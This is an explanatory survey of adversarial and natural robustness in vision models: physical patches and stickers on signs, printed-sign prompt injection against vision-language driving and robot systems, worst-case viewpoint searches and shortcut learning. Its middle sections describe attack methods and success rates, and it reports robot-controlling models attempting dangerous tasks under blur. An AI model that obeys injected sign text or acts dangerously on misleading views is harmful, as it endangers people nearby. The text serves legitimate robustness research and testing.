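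Xie and colleagues point out that the "attacker" may be someone escaping a stalker. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a car was disguised to confuse Flock surveillance cameras. Both cases are adversarial because the definition requires that someone chose the input to cause an error, but not that they acted with malice.

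Robot arms are vulnerable as well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied models that turn camera images and a written task into movements. They assumed that the attacker could see only the start of a robot's movement and then had to leave the patch unchanged for the rest of it. The patch still significantly reduced the robots' success at their tasks, in simulation and in the real world.

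*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes RoboSpoof, an experiment that provides the most useful comparison between attacks and natural disturbances. Five current AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, took turns controlling a two-armed robot with three cameras. The researchers gave the robot tasks it should have refused, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, or pouring a person a drink from a bottle labelled bleach. The bottles were empty, and another AI model judged whether the robot had attempted the task.

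| What the cameras showed | Dangerous attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The real scene | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| The same scene, blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| A disguised scene, such as an apple in place of the doll | 291 of 300 | 97% |

Blur did nearly as much harm as deliberate deception. When a model is shown a convincing apple, the images contain no evidence of a doll, and perhaps no model could do better from the images alone. A blurred image, however, shows that something is wrong with the view, so a cautious system could stop. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks under blur, while the other four models attempted between 97% and 100%. A regulator who looked only at the attack figures would miss the blur failure, which is easier to fix and can be caused by a dirty lens.

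### Stripes, labels and written instructions

Some objects cause errors with little or no optimisation. A stereo camera judges distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side and measuring how far it has shifted. If the scene contains many identical stripes, the camera may match a stripe with its neighbour and get the distance wrong. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A self-driving system underestimated its distance to part of the car by enough to trigger braking.

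Stripes on a fence can cause the same kind of error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says that no sophisticated attacker is necessary and that the issue "becomes a safety problem". As a remedy, her team changed how the system handles repeated patterns, which should help whether the pattern comes from a projector or a fence.

Written words can mislead a model that has learned to connect pictures with text. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI put a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, identified the apple as an iPod. The attack works without a computed pattern because it exploits the model's ability to read text, which is usually helpful since the writing on an object often identifies it.

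The consequences are greater when a model also makes decisions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a physical form of prompt injection, showing printed signs to systems that use an image-reading language model to control a vehicle. In one case, a driving system correctly stopped for crossing pedestrians despite a sign saying "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word. Signs chosen by searching over wording, colour, size and position succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases when a drone was looking for a particular vehicle, 81.8% in simulated driving and at least 87% on a small robotic car.

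The instruction could also be on a label stuck to a kitchen appliance. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers labels, notices and wall signs, but its experiments put the words directly into the text that the robot's model receives. A robot using a real camera would misread some of the writing, so the paper's success rates are an upper limit.

A car can't ignore all text, because it must obey some signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited photographs of real streets. The model treated an advertisement as an instruction and turned right. When told to drive forward, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and kept going. A test that only checks whether added text changes the model's behaviour would detect the first error but miss the second, because the model should have responded to the road sign.

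### Why a patch is not a small perturbation

The usual limit of a few brightness steps per pixel does not suit stickers. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph affects about 2,500 pixels, any of which may change from black to white, a difference of 255 steps. Raising the limit to 255 would admit the sticker, but it would also admit every other photograph, including one of a genuine speed limit sign. The right answer would then vary within the set, so a tester could learn nothing about the model from the maximum.

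Researchers therefore limit the area instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, confines the patch to a small region of the image and leaves its content unrestricted. This works better, but a patch limited to 5% of the photograph could still cover the whole of a distant stop sign. For road signs, it would make more sense to limit the patch to a share of the sign's surface and to require that a person can still read the sign.

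A physical attack also can't be as faint as a digital one, because a camera has to be able to register the change, as Eykholt and colleagues note. A visible change may still go unchallenged, because people rarely check what a camera records, and those who notice a patch may take it for art, as Brown and colleagues suggest.

Digital and physical attacks also differ in when the change happens. In a digital attack, someone alters the image after the camera has recorded it, as in RoboSpoof. A sticker on an object is part of the scene, so the camera records it accurately, and checks that detect tampering with an image file would find nothing wrong. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a method between the two, which puts a sticker with dots on the camera itself and leaves the objects in front of it unchanged. Dirt on the lens enters the system at the same point.

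### One sticker, three causes

Suppose a postcard-sized black-and-white sticker appears on a stop sign. A driverless taxi classifies the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 85 of 100 video frames and drives through the junction. The sticker could have got there in at least three ways.

An attacker may have designed the sticker to cause a crash, using a copy of the taxi's model. Or a teenager may have found the design online, liked it and printed it; Brown and colleagues warned that people could share patches over the internet for others to print. Or a skate shop may have adopted the design as its logo, and an employee may have put the sticker on the sign as an advertisement. If the sticker, its position and the light are the same in each case, the model receives the same pixels and makes the same error.

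| Who placed the sticker | Adversarial? | Natural? | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | No | Yes, if the training photographs had no such stickers |
| Teenager | No | Only if "natural" includes vandalism | Same as for the attacker |
| Advertiser | No | Only if "natural" includes advertising | Same, and probably on many signs |

The teenager and the advertiser fit the classes badly. Neither wanted the taxi to make a mistake, so the sticker isn't an attack, but it isn't a natural condition like fog either, because a person chose to put it there. A manufacturer could test for attacks and bad weather without ever testing an ordinary sticker. Distribution shift is the only label that may cover the attacker, the teenager and the advertiser, but it is the least useful for predicting what each will do next. The attacker may respond to a fix by designing a new sticker, the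 teenager has probably lost interest, and the advertiser may have a thousand more to put up.

### What an investigator could establish

Establishing whether the sticker caused the error is the easy part. Eykholt and colleagues counted a misreading as a success for the attack only if the model read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. An investigator with access to the taxi's model could make the same comparison at the junction.

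It is harder to show whether someone designed the sticker to fool a model, but two tests could help. The investigator could try thousands of ordinary stickers of the same size in the same place. If almost none of them produced "speed limit 45", chance would be an unlikely explanation for this one, though still a possible one. If one ordinary sticker in 10,000 has this effect and a large city has 50,000 stickers on its signs, about five of them will have it by accident. The investigator could also try the sticker on other models. Few of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tested also worked on commercial cars, so one that works only on this taxi would suggest that its designer had a copy of the taxi's model.

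Proof that somebody designed the pattern to fool a model doesn't establish anything with certainty about the person who put the sticker up. The teenager's copy and the shop's logo would pass all these tests, because somebody did design the pattern for that purpose. To learn who placed the sticker and why, the investigator would need evidence from outside the image, such as security footage, messages, a printer's order or the same logo on a hundred lamp posts.

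Sometimes the object will be gone. Burbano and colleagues assume that an attacker may show a sign on a removable display and delete the message afterwards, and a projected pattern disappears when someone switches off the projector. The investigator then depends on what the taxi recorded. If it kept its video, the investigator can still make the comparison with a clean sign, but if it kept only the model's output, "speed limit 45", the investigator can't tell whether the cause was a sticker or fog.

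## Worst-case searches over natural changes

In a worst-case search over natural changes, testers choose a family of ordinary changes, such as camera angles or amounts of fog. They search that family for changes that cause errors and report the worst result for each input. The search program may be almost the same as one that designs adversarial stickers for a stop sign.

### How the search works

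To test a sign-reading model for rotation, testers first limit the angle, such as to 30 degrees either way, so that the right answer stays the same. Half a turn, for example, would make a left arrow point right. A *grid search* then tries evenly spaced angles, while a *random search* tries randomly chosen ones. A *gradient search* starts at one angle and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the loss. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly at every angle tried.

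Suppose testers show a model 100 images at ten angles each, and the model fails on each image at exactly one angle. It answers 900 of 1,000 correctly, so its average accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because it fails on every image at some angle. Another model might fail on ten images at all ten angles and never fail on the other 90. Its average and worst-case accuracy would both be 90%.

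The result depends on how thoroughly the testers search. If they drew ten random angles per image, allowing repeats, they would miss the bad angle on about 35 of the first model's 100 images (0.9¹⁰) and report about 35% accuracy instead of 0%. Missed failures can only raise the reported accuracy, so it is never below the true worst case. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that the true worst case is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under every change in the set, however the change comes about, and an incomplete search doesn't establish that bound.

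### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared these search methods on image classifiers. It allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size. The grid search combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each image.

| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
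|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient search took 200 steps with full access to the model, yet did no better than a single random guess on CIFAR-10 and barely better on ImageNet. The same kind of search usually finds something close to the worst case for small pixel changes, but for rotations and shifts the loss has many low peaks, and the search gets stuck on one of them. A company that reused its standard attack software could therefore report a worst-case accuracy of 63% on ImageNet when the grid shows it is at most 31%. The true figure could be lower still, because the grid may miss failures between its points.

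On ImageNet, adding random rotations and shifts during training raised accuracy on the full grid only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by drawing ten random changes for each training image and training on the most damaging one. This raised grid accuracy to 52.8%, with no loss on unaltered images.

Training against pixel attacks did not solve the problem either. It raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 6.0%, and on a set of handwritten digits it reduced it from 26.0% to 1.2%. The researchers concluded that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations are largely separate. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cautions that such comparisons cover only a few common perturbations. Even so, these comparisons show that passing a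 pixel-attack test is poor evidence that a camera can read a crooked sign.

### Poses and viewpoints

A car may also meet familiar objects in unfamiliar positions, such as a lorry lying on its side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, using random positions and orientations. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects were in ordinary poses, but only 3.09% for the median object in random poses. Turning an object by as little as 8 degrees could cause an error. Over 99% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same photographs.

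The 3.09% average is low largely because the researchers made every orientation equally likely, which gave an upside-down fire truck as much weight as an upright one. Such poses are rare, but they do occur, and the researchers found online photographs of overturned vehicles that the classifier misclassified. They also cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

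Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched over camera positions and applied the method to real objects. From 100 photographs of an object, their software builds a 3D representation that it can draw from new viewpoints. It then looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints:

> choose p to maximise E ℓ(h(R(v)), y) + λ · H(p), with v ∼ p

Here v is the camera's position and direction, R(v) is the picture from there, and p gives the probability of each viewpoint. The entropy H(p) is larger when p is more spread out, and λ sets how much weight the entropy gets. With λ at zero, one of the camera's angles had a standard deviation of about 5 degrees, and a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified the pictures from 92% of the viewpoints. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation was about 22 degrees and the figure was 89%. For random viewpoints, it was 54%.

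The size of the region matters for safety because a moving car is more likely to pass through a wide range of bad viewpoints than to hit one exact spot. A larger region also makes the results easier to reproduce with a real camera, which nobody can position perfectly. Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects from near the viewpoints the search had found. The classifier was wrong in 81% to 100% of frames for seven of them and in none for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

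The researchers also built a fixed test set from their results, ImageNet-V, with 10,000 computer-rendered images of 100 objects from bad viewpoints. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored between 70% and 80% on natural viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) then made classifiers significantly more robust by training them against bad viewpoints. Alcorn and colleagues had tried similar training with their 30 objects, but the benefit did not carry over well to new objects of the same classes.

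### Newer models, robots and driving scenes

Larger models that handle both images and text have similar weaknesses. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from single photographs, searched for ways to move the pictured objects in 3D that would mislead such models, and reproduced the failures with physical objects. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two images showed the same object after a rotation or a change of size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, was nearly perfect on photographs but much worse on symbols and sketches, especially after rotation. That is a concern for road signs, many of which are symbols.

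*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read an image both upright and upside down but could not predict the upside-down version from the upright one.

*Eva-VLA* (2025) describes a way to test robots that turn images and written tasks into movements by searching over object positions, lighting and adversarial patches. The search runs in simulation and needs no access to the model's inner workings. The same test program produces both badly placed lamps and deliberately designed patches, although a regulator might assign them to different categories.

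A taxi company could search whole driving scenes in a similar way. In a simulator, it could vary the fog, the height of the sun and the moment a pedestrian steps into the road, and look for the combination that leaves the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. But ten settings for each of six conditions make a million simulations, so the company would have to rely on an incomplete search and could not rule out a worse case.

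### Photographs selected because models failed

Testers can also search through existing photographs. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and removed every picture that ResNet-50 classifiers got right. They also removed pictures where a classifier gave the right answer more than 15% confidence, limited how often each type of mistake could appear, and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the classifiers' filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, and further selection reduced these to a shortlist of 1,452 and then to a final 80.

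The finished collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select them, scored about 2%. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The low score shows that different models share weaknesses, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept about one in a thousand of the dragonfly pictures they downloaded, and they chose those because a model had failed on them.

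The difficulty also depends on which model filtered the photographs. Those in ImageNet-A were worst cases for ResNet-50. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

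ImageNet-C, by contrast, tests every classifier under the same 75 conditions, which do not depend on any model's mistakes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined these as 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, the benchmark divides the classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older model, and averages the 15 results. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, where 100 means as many errors as AlexNet.

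The values behind that average range from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. The average gives frosted glass as much weight as fog, so it does not reflect real driving conditions and could improve while performance in fog got worse. The collection also leaves out rotations, shifts and objects that block the view, so the score does not directly measure performance on those.

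### Whether artificial changes predict real ones

Adding fog with software is much cheaper than collecting new photographs, so it would help if one predicted performance on the other. Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 models in 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better model tends to do better on every test. Their measure is *effective robustness*:

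> effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the model's score on ordinary ones

Suppose models that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 68% on a new collection. A model that scores 80% on the ordinary photographs and 71% on the new collection has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

The researchers then compared effective robustness on four collections of unmodified images with performance under artificial changes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

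| Unmodified images | Correlation with robustness to software-made damage | Correlation with robustness to pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The measures were largely uncorrelated. Even at the highest correlation, 0.61, performance under software-made damage accounts for only about 37% (0.61²) of the variation in effective robustness. Performance under some individual changes, such as brightness, predicted robustness to real shifts better than the overall average did, but training on those changes did not make models substantially more robust to real shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but the gains were small.

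Taori and colleagues also ran a worst-case test on unmodified video, in which a model failed if it misclassified a frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. On one video collection, models trained against pixel attacks beat the accuracy predicted from their single-frame scores by an average of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. A manufacturer could correctly call such a model more robust by the first measure, even though it makes more mistakes in the worst conditions.

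Other results are mixed. Taori and colleagues report that combining two training methods based on artificial image changes gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. On ImageNet-V, Dong and colleagues found that neither adversarial training nor artificial variation of the training images worked well. But the later study that Gojić and colleagues cite achieved comparable robustness to artificial and real changes. Whether robustness carries over seems to depend on the particular change and shift.

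### Training against learned weather

A worst-case search over snow is difficult partly because nobody has an exact formula for snow. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most common disturbances lack a mathematical description of what is plausible, so testers have no well-defined set to search. Robey and colleagues address this with model-based training, which learns the change from examples.

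The developers collect photographs of clear and snowy roads, which need no labels, and use them to train a program that adds snow to clear photographs. This program serves as the function G in the risk formula. They then carry out adversarial training on labelled photographs, searching over the settings of G instead of over pixel changes. One version draws several random settings and keeps the worst, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations. Another uses a gradient search, and a third simply trains on random settings. On parts of ImageNet-C, such as snow and frost, the method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other methods. The researchers also combined two learned changes, and applied a change learned from one collection of photographs to another.

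The protection can only be as good as G. If G never produces a picture in which snow covers half a sign, no search over its settings will find that case. Robey and colleagues found that better versions of G led to more robust classifiers. A regulator assessing such a system would need to check the artificial snow as well as the classifier's score.

### Is the tester an attacker?

Researchers describe these searches both as attacks and as safety tests, sometimes in the same paper. Alcorn and colleagues present their work as a study of natural errors but call the results "adversarial poses". Dong and colleagues search for "adversarial viewpoints" and publish the resulting images as a test of distribution shift. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the pose search on the boundary between the two fields. It puts the word "attack" in quotation marks but lists a goal, a set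 of allowed strategies and a level of knowledge, as it would for a real attacker.

There is a good case for calling the search an attack. The tester selects inputs because they cause errors, as the definition of adversarial robustness requires, and often uses detailed knowledge of the model to find them. Dong and colleagues also warn that malicious people could use their method, and a list of viewpoints that cause errors would help the fraudster who wants a taxi to run a stop sign.

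On the other hand, the tester chooses the input only in the laboratory. Engineers crash cars into walls to learn what happens in accidents, without assuming that drivers will do it on purpose. Engstrom and colleagues argue that rotations should worry people outside security too, since a few random tries are often enough to find a failure. Ordinary users would then encounter these failures by chance.

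Separating how a tester found a failure from how it would happen in use resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a search shows that a camera misreads a stop sign tilted by 20 degrees. A safety engineer needs to know how often signs lean that far after storms and collisions, while a security engineer needs to know how easily someone could tilt one, which may take only a spanner and a few minutes. If a regulator classified the same test result as only natural or only adversarial because of the search method, one of the two risks would go unexamined.

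### When the worst case matters without an attacker

A rare failure can happen every day in a system that is used enough. If 10,000 taxis each read 500 signs a day, the fleet makes five million readings. A condition that occurs once in a million readings and always causes an error will produce about five misread signs a day. A random test of 10,000 pictures would probably not include that condition. Five errors a day hardly matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but five misread signs at road junctions could kill people.

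Some natural conditions also persist. In the ten-angle example, each image had one bad angle, and the 90% average treated all ten angles as equally likely. But a real sign that hangs at its bad angle stays there, so taxis at that junction routinely face the worst case, and every taxi with the same model misreads the sign until someone straightens it.

Worst-case results mislead when the worst condition almost never occurs. Suppose every sign has some condition under which model A misreads it, but such a condition occurs only once in 100 million readings. Model B always misreads 1% of signs and never misreads the rest. Worst-case accuracy is 0% for A and 99% for B. In a fleet that makes five million readings a day, A would make one error every 20 days, while B would make about 50,000 errors a day.

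Testers can reduce this problem by limiting the search to conditions the system is likely to meet. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) defines a robot's robustness to viewpoint over the range of cameras expected in use. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) sets numerical ranges for its robot tests, such as moving the camera up to twice as far from the scene and turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. For a taxi, a company could measure how far real signs lean, search that range thoroughly, and test separately for rare but dangerous sights such as overturned lorries. The measured range would still not cover the fraudster, who can tilt a sign beyond it.

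## Spurious correlations

A model that recognises stop signs partly by the hedges behind them may do very well on photographs from the roads where engineers collected its training data. A hedge has no bearing on what a sign means, but training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is part of the model from the start, unlike a patch or a bad camera angle, which causes trouble only when it affects an image. The shortcut can later cause failures under distribution shift, in natural conditions or under attack.

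### How a model learns a shortcut

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied the problem with Waterbirds, a collection of images they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, have an ocean or lake behind them, and 95% of landbirds have a forest. The other 5% of each group have the opposite background. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

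The labels don't specify that the model should use the bird rather than the background, which is large and easy to recognise. A model that answers "waterbird" when the picture contains water and "landbird" otherwise correctly classifies about 95% of the training images. Only the remaining 240 or so of the 4,795 images still produce large errors and push the model towards using the bird's shape. A large network can also memorise those images one by one, which removes the training error without teaching it much about gulls in forests.

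The results fit this account. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%.

Average accuracy barely reflects errors on waterbirds on land because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training images, as an ordinary random test would. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those images, so misclassifying all of them would lower a model's average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

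One remedy is to train on the worst group instead of the average:

> worst-group risk = max over groups g of E ℓ(h(x), y), with (x, y) ∼ P_g

P_g is the distribution of images within group g. This is a distributionally robust risk whose neighbourhood N(P) contains every mixture of the four groups. A mixture's average loss can never exceed that of its worst group, so the maximum over N(P) is the largest of the four groups' average losses.

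| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The two models trained with early stopping differ by less than a point on average and by 79 points in the worst group. Early stopping helps worst-group training because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which leaves nothing to improve in the worst one. However, worst-group training requires someone to label the groups in the training data, and so to suspect the shortcut beforehand.

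### Hospital marks in X-rays

Some medical models also rely on spurious correlations. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites studies in which models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on hospital-specific marks and did poorly at new hospitals.

A model may learn to rely on a hospital's mark on an X-ray because the mark helps predict the diagnosis. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 40% of those from hospital A show pneumonia but only 2% of those from hospital B. A model that flags every image with hospital A's mark finds 40 of every 42 cases, about 95%, without using any information about the lungs.

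This model could fail in ways that a regulator would put in different classes:

- Hospital A starts screening healthy people, so its mark no longer goes with pneumonia. Each X-ray looks like the ones in training, but the proportions have changed, which makes this a distribution shift.
- A patient at hospital B has pneumonia, and the model misses it. Nobody chose this, and nothing about the data has changed, since 2% of hospital B's patients always had pneumonia. It is a natural failure on an unusual case.
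- Someone pastes hospital A's mark onto a healthy person's X-ray to support a false insurance claim. This is an attack, and it takes no access to the model, only a good guess about what the model relies on.

An attacker might also plant the correlation in the training data. The handwritten "iPod" note on the apple worked because the model similarly relied on something other than the object. A developer could fix all three failures by getting the model to ignore the mark. Blocking only edited X-rays would stop the fraud but leave the other two failures.

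### Are adversarial examples shortcuts?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that tiny pixel attacks also work through features the model was right to find predictive. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure it in two ways:

> usefulness = E [ y · f(x) ]
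>
> usefulness under attack = E [ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.5. If an attacker can always move its value f by 0.8 in the harmful direction, its usefulness under attack is −0.3, and it points to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but *non-robust*. Standard training doesn't discourage its use, because the ordinary loss depends only on usefulness without an attack.

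In their main experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard model put it in another class, then changed the label to match. A picture that any person would call a cat might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new model on these images, which looked entirely mislabelled, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images |
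|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because every cat was relabelled "deer". A model that learned only from the visible animals would classify ordinary cats as deer and score close to zero. The actual model scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unperturbed deer.

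The replies mostly accept the experiment but dispute how broadly its findings apply. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that some visible features of the new class had leaked into the perturbations, explaining at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Leakage is a weaker objection to the experiment with fixed classes, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 model while ten similar models still classified the images correctly. They succeeded on the target model 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new model scored 2.5% on ordinary images, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful to learn.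 Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Eliminating perturbations like Nakkiran's would still leave the adversarial examples that do come from useful features.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how many attacks exploit quirks of one model and how many exploit features that other models also learn. They trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points and checked whether attacks on the original also changed the copies' output. Some successful attacks changed the copies' combined output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, which suggests they exploited a quirk of the original. These made up 39.6% of successful attacks with perturbations of up to 3 brightness steps, but only 0.2% with up to 8. The cut-off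 is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Still, a strong attack on a standard model seems to work mainly through features that other models have learned too.

Researchers also disagree about whether these features deserve the name. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider them closer to shortcuts. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, models trained with labels on non-robust features alone kept 64.5% of the accuracy they would have had if trained on natural images. Models trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and instead matches altered copies of the same picture, kept 7.4%. With robust features, models kept 88.0% when trained with labels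 and 77.5% when trained by contrastive learning. Non-robust features are therefore useful for a narrower range of tasks, although a feature can be useless for matching pictures and still predict the label.

A newer explanation is that features interfere with each other inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*, but activating one feature then partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports roughly twice as much of this interference in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable, and presents it as an addition to the older explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026)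 connects the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features, which reduces interference because the network has fewer features to represent.

### Training against attacks can strengthen a shortcut

Moayeri and colleagues found that training against attacks can push a model away from the features people use. This is the opposite of what should happen if attacks exploit features that people would not use.

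Their theory concerns a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Core* features determine the right answer y, while spurious features merely correlate with them. Under attack, the expected squared error becomes

> adversarial loss = E [ ( |y − prediction| + ε · size(weights) )² ]

where ε is the attacker's budget. How to measure the size of the weights depends on what limits the attack. An ℓ2 limit caps the total length of the perturbation, and the size is then the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each feature separately, and the size is then the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

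Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature then makes the same predictions as a model with a weight of 0.5 on each. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the first model's prediction by 0.1 but the second's by only 0.071, because the attacker has to split the budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore selects the second model, which uses the spurious feature. If the correlation later reverses, the contributions of the two features cancel and that model's output is always zero.

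With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can change both features by 0.1, so both models' predictions can move by 0.1 and spreading the weight across the features doesn't help. But if the spurious feature takes values three times as large, the same perturbation is smaller relative to it. A weight of one third on that feature is then enough, and the attacker can move the prediction by only 0.033.

Real images are much messier than this, so Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten with ℓ2 limits and ten with ℓ∞ limits, on five image datasets. One of these, ImageNet-9, directly tests the effect of backgrounds by comparing accuracy when the new background comes from another picture of the same class with accuracy when it is random. The gap was larger than for the standard model in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The ResNet-50 with the strongest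 ℓ2 training lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background was random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models had a wider accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than the standard models did.

Adversarially trained models are less accurate overall, which could produce some of these differences. The researchers therefore also calculated the ratio of each model's accuracy on altered images to its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio stayed roughly constant on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur cover both object and background. It was lower for the adversarially trained models on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unfamiliar settings. ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint, so backgrounds may not account for the whole drop. Combined with the results on pasted backgrounds, the evidence is fairly strong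 for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training.

These findings can look like a contradiction of Ilyas and colleagues, but the two groups were probably observing different features. Whether a feature survives a small perturbation is one matter, and whether it holds in new places is another. For a stop sign, the combinations might be:

| | Holds on new roads | Fails on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives small pixel changes** | The red octagon | The hedge behind the sign |
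| **Small pixel changes can reverse it** | A faint texture of the sign's coating | A faint pattern left by one camera model |

Adversarial training discourages a model from using the features in the bottom row. It does not specifically discourage the model from using the hedge, and a model that no longer uses faint textures may rely on the hedge more.

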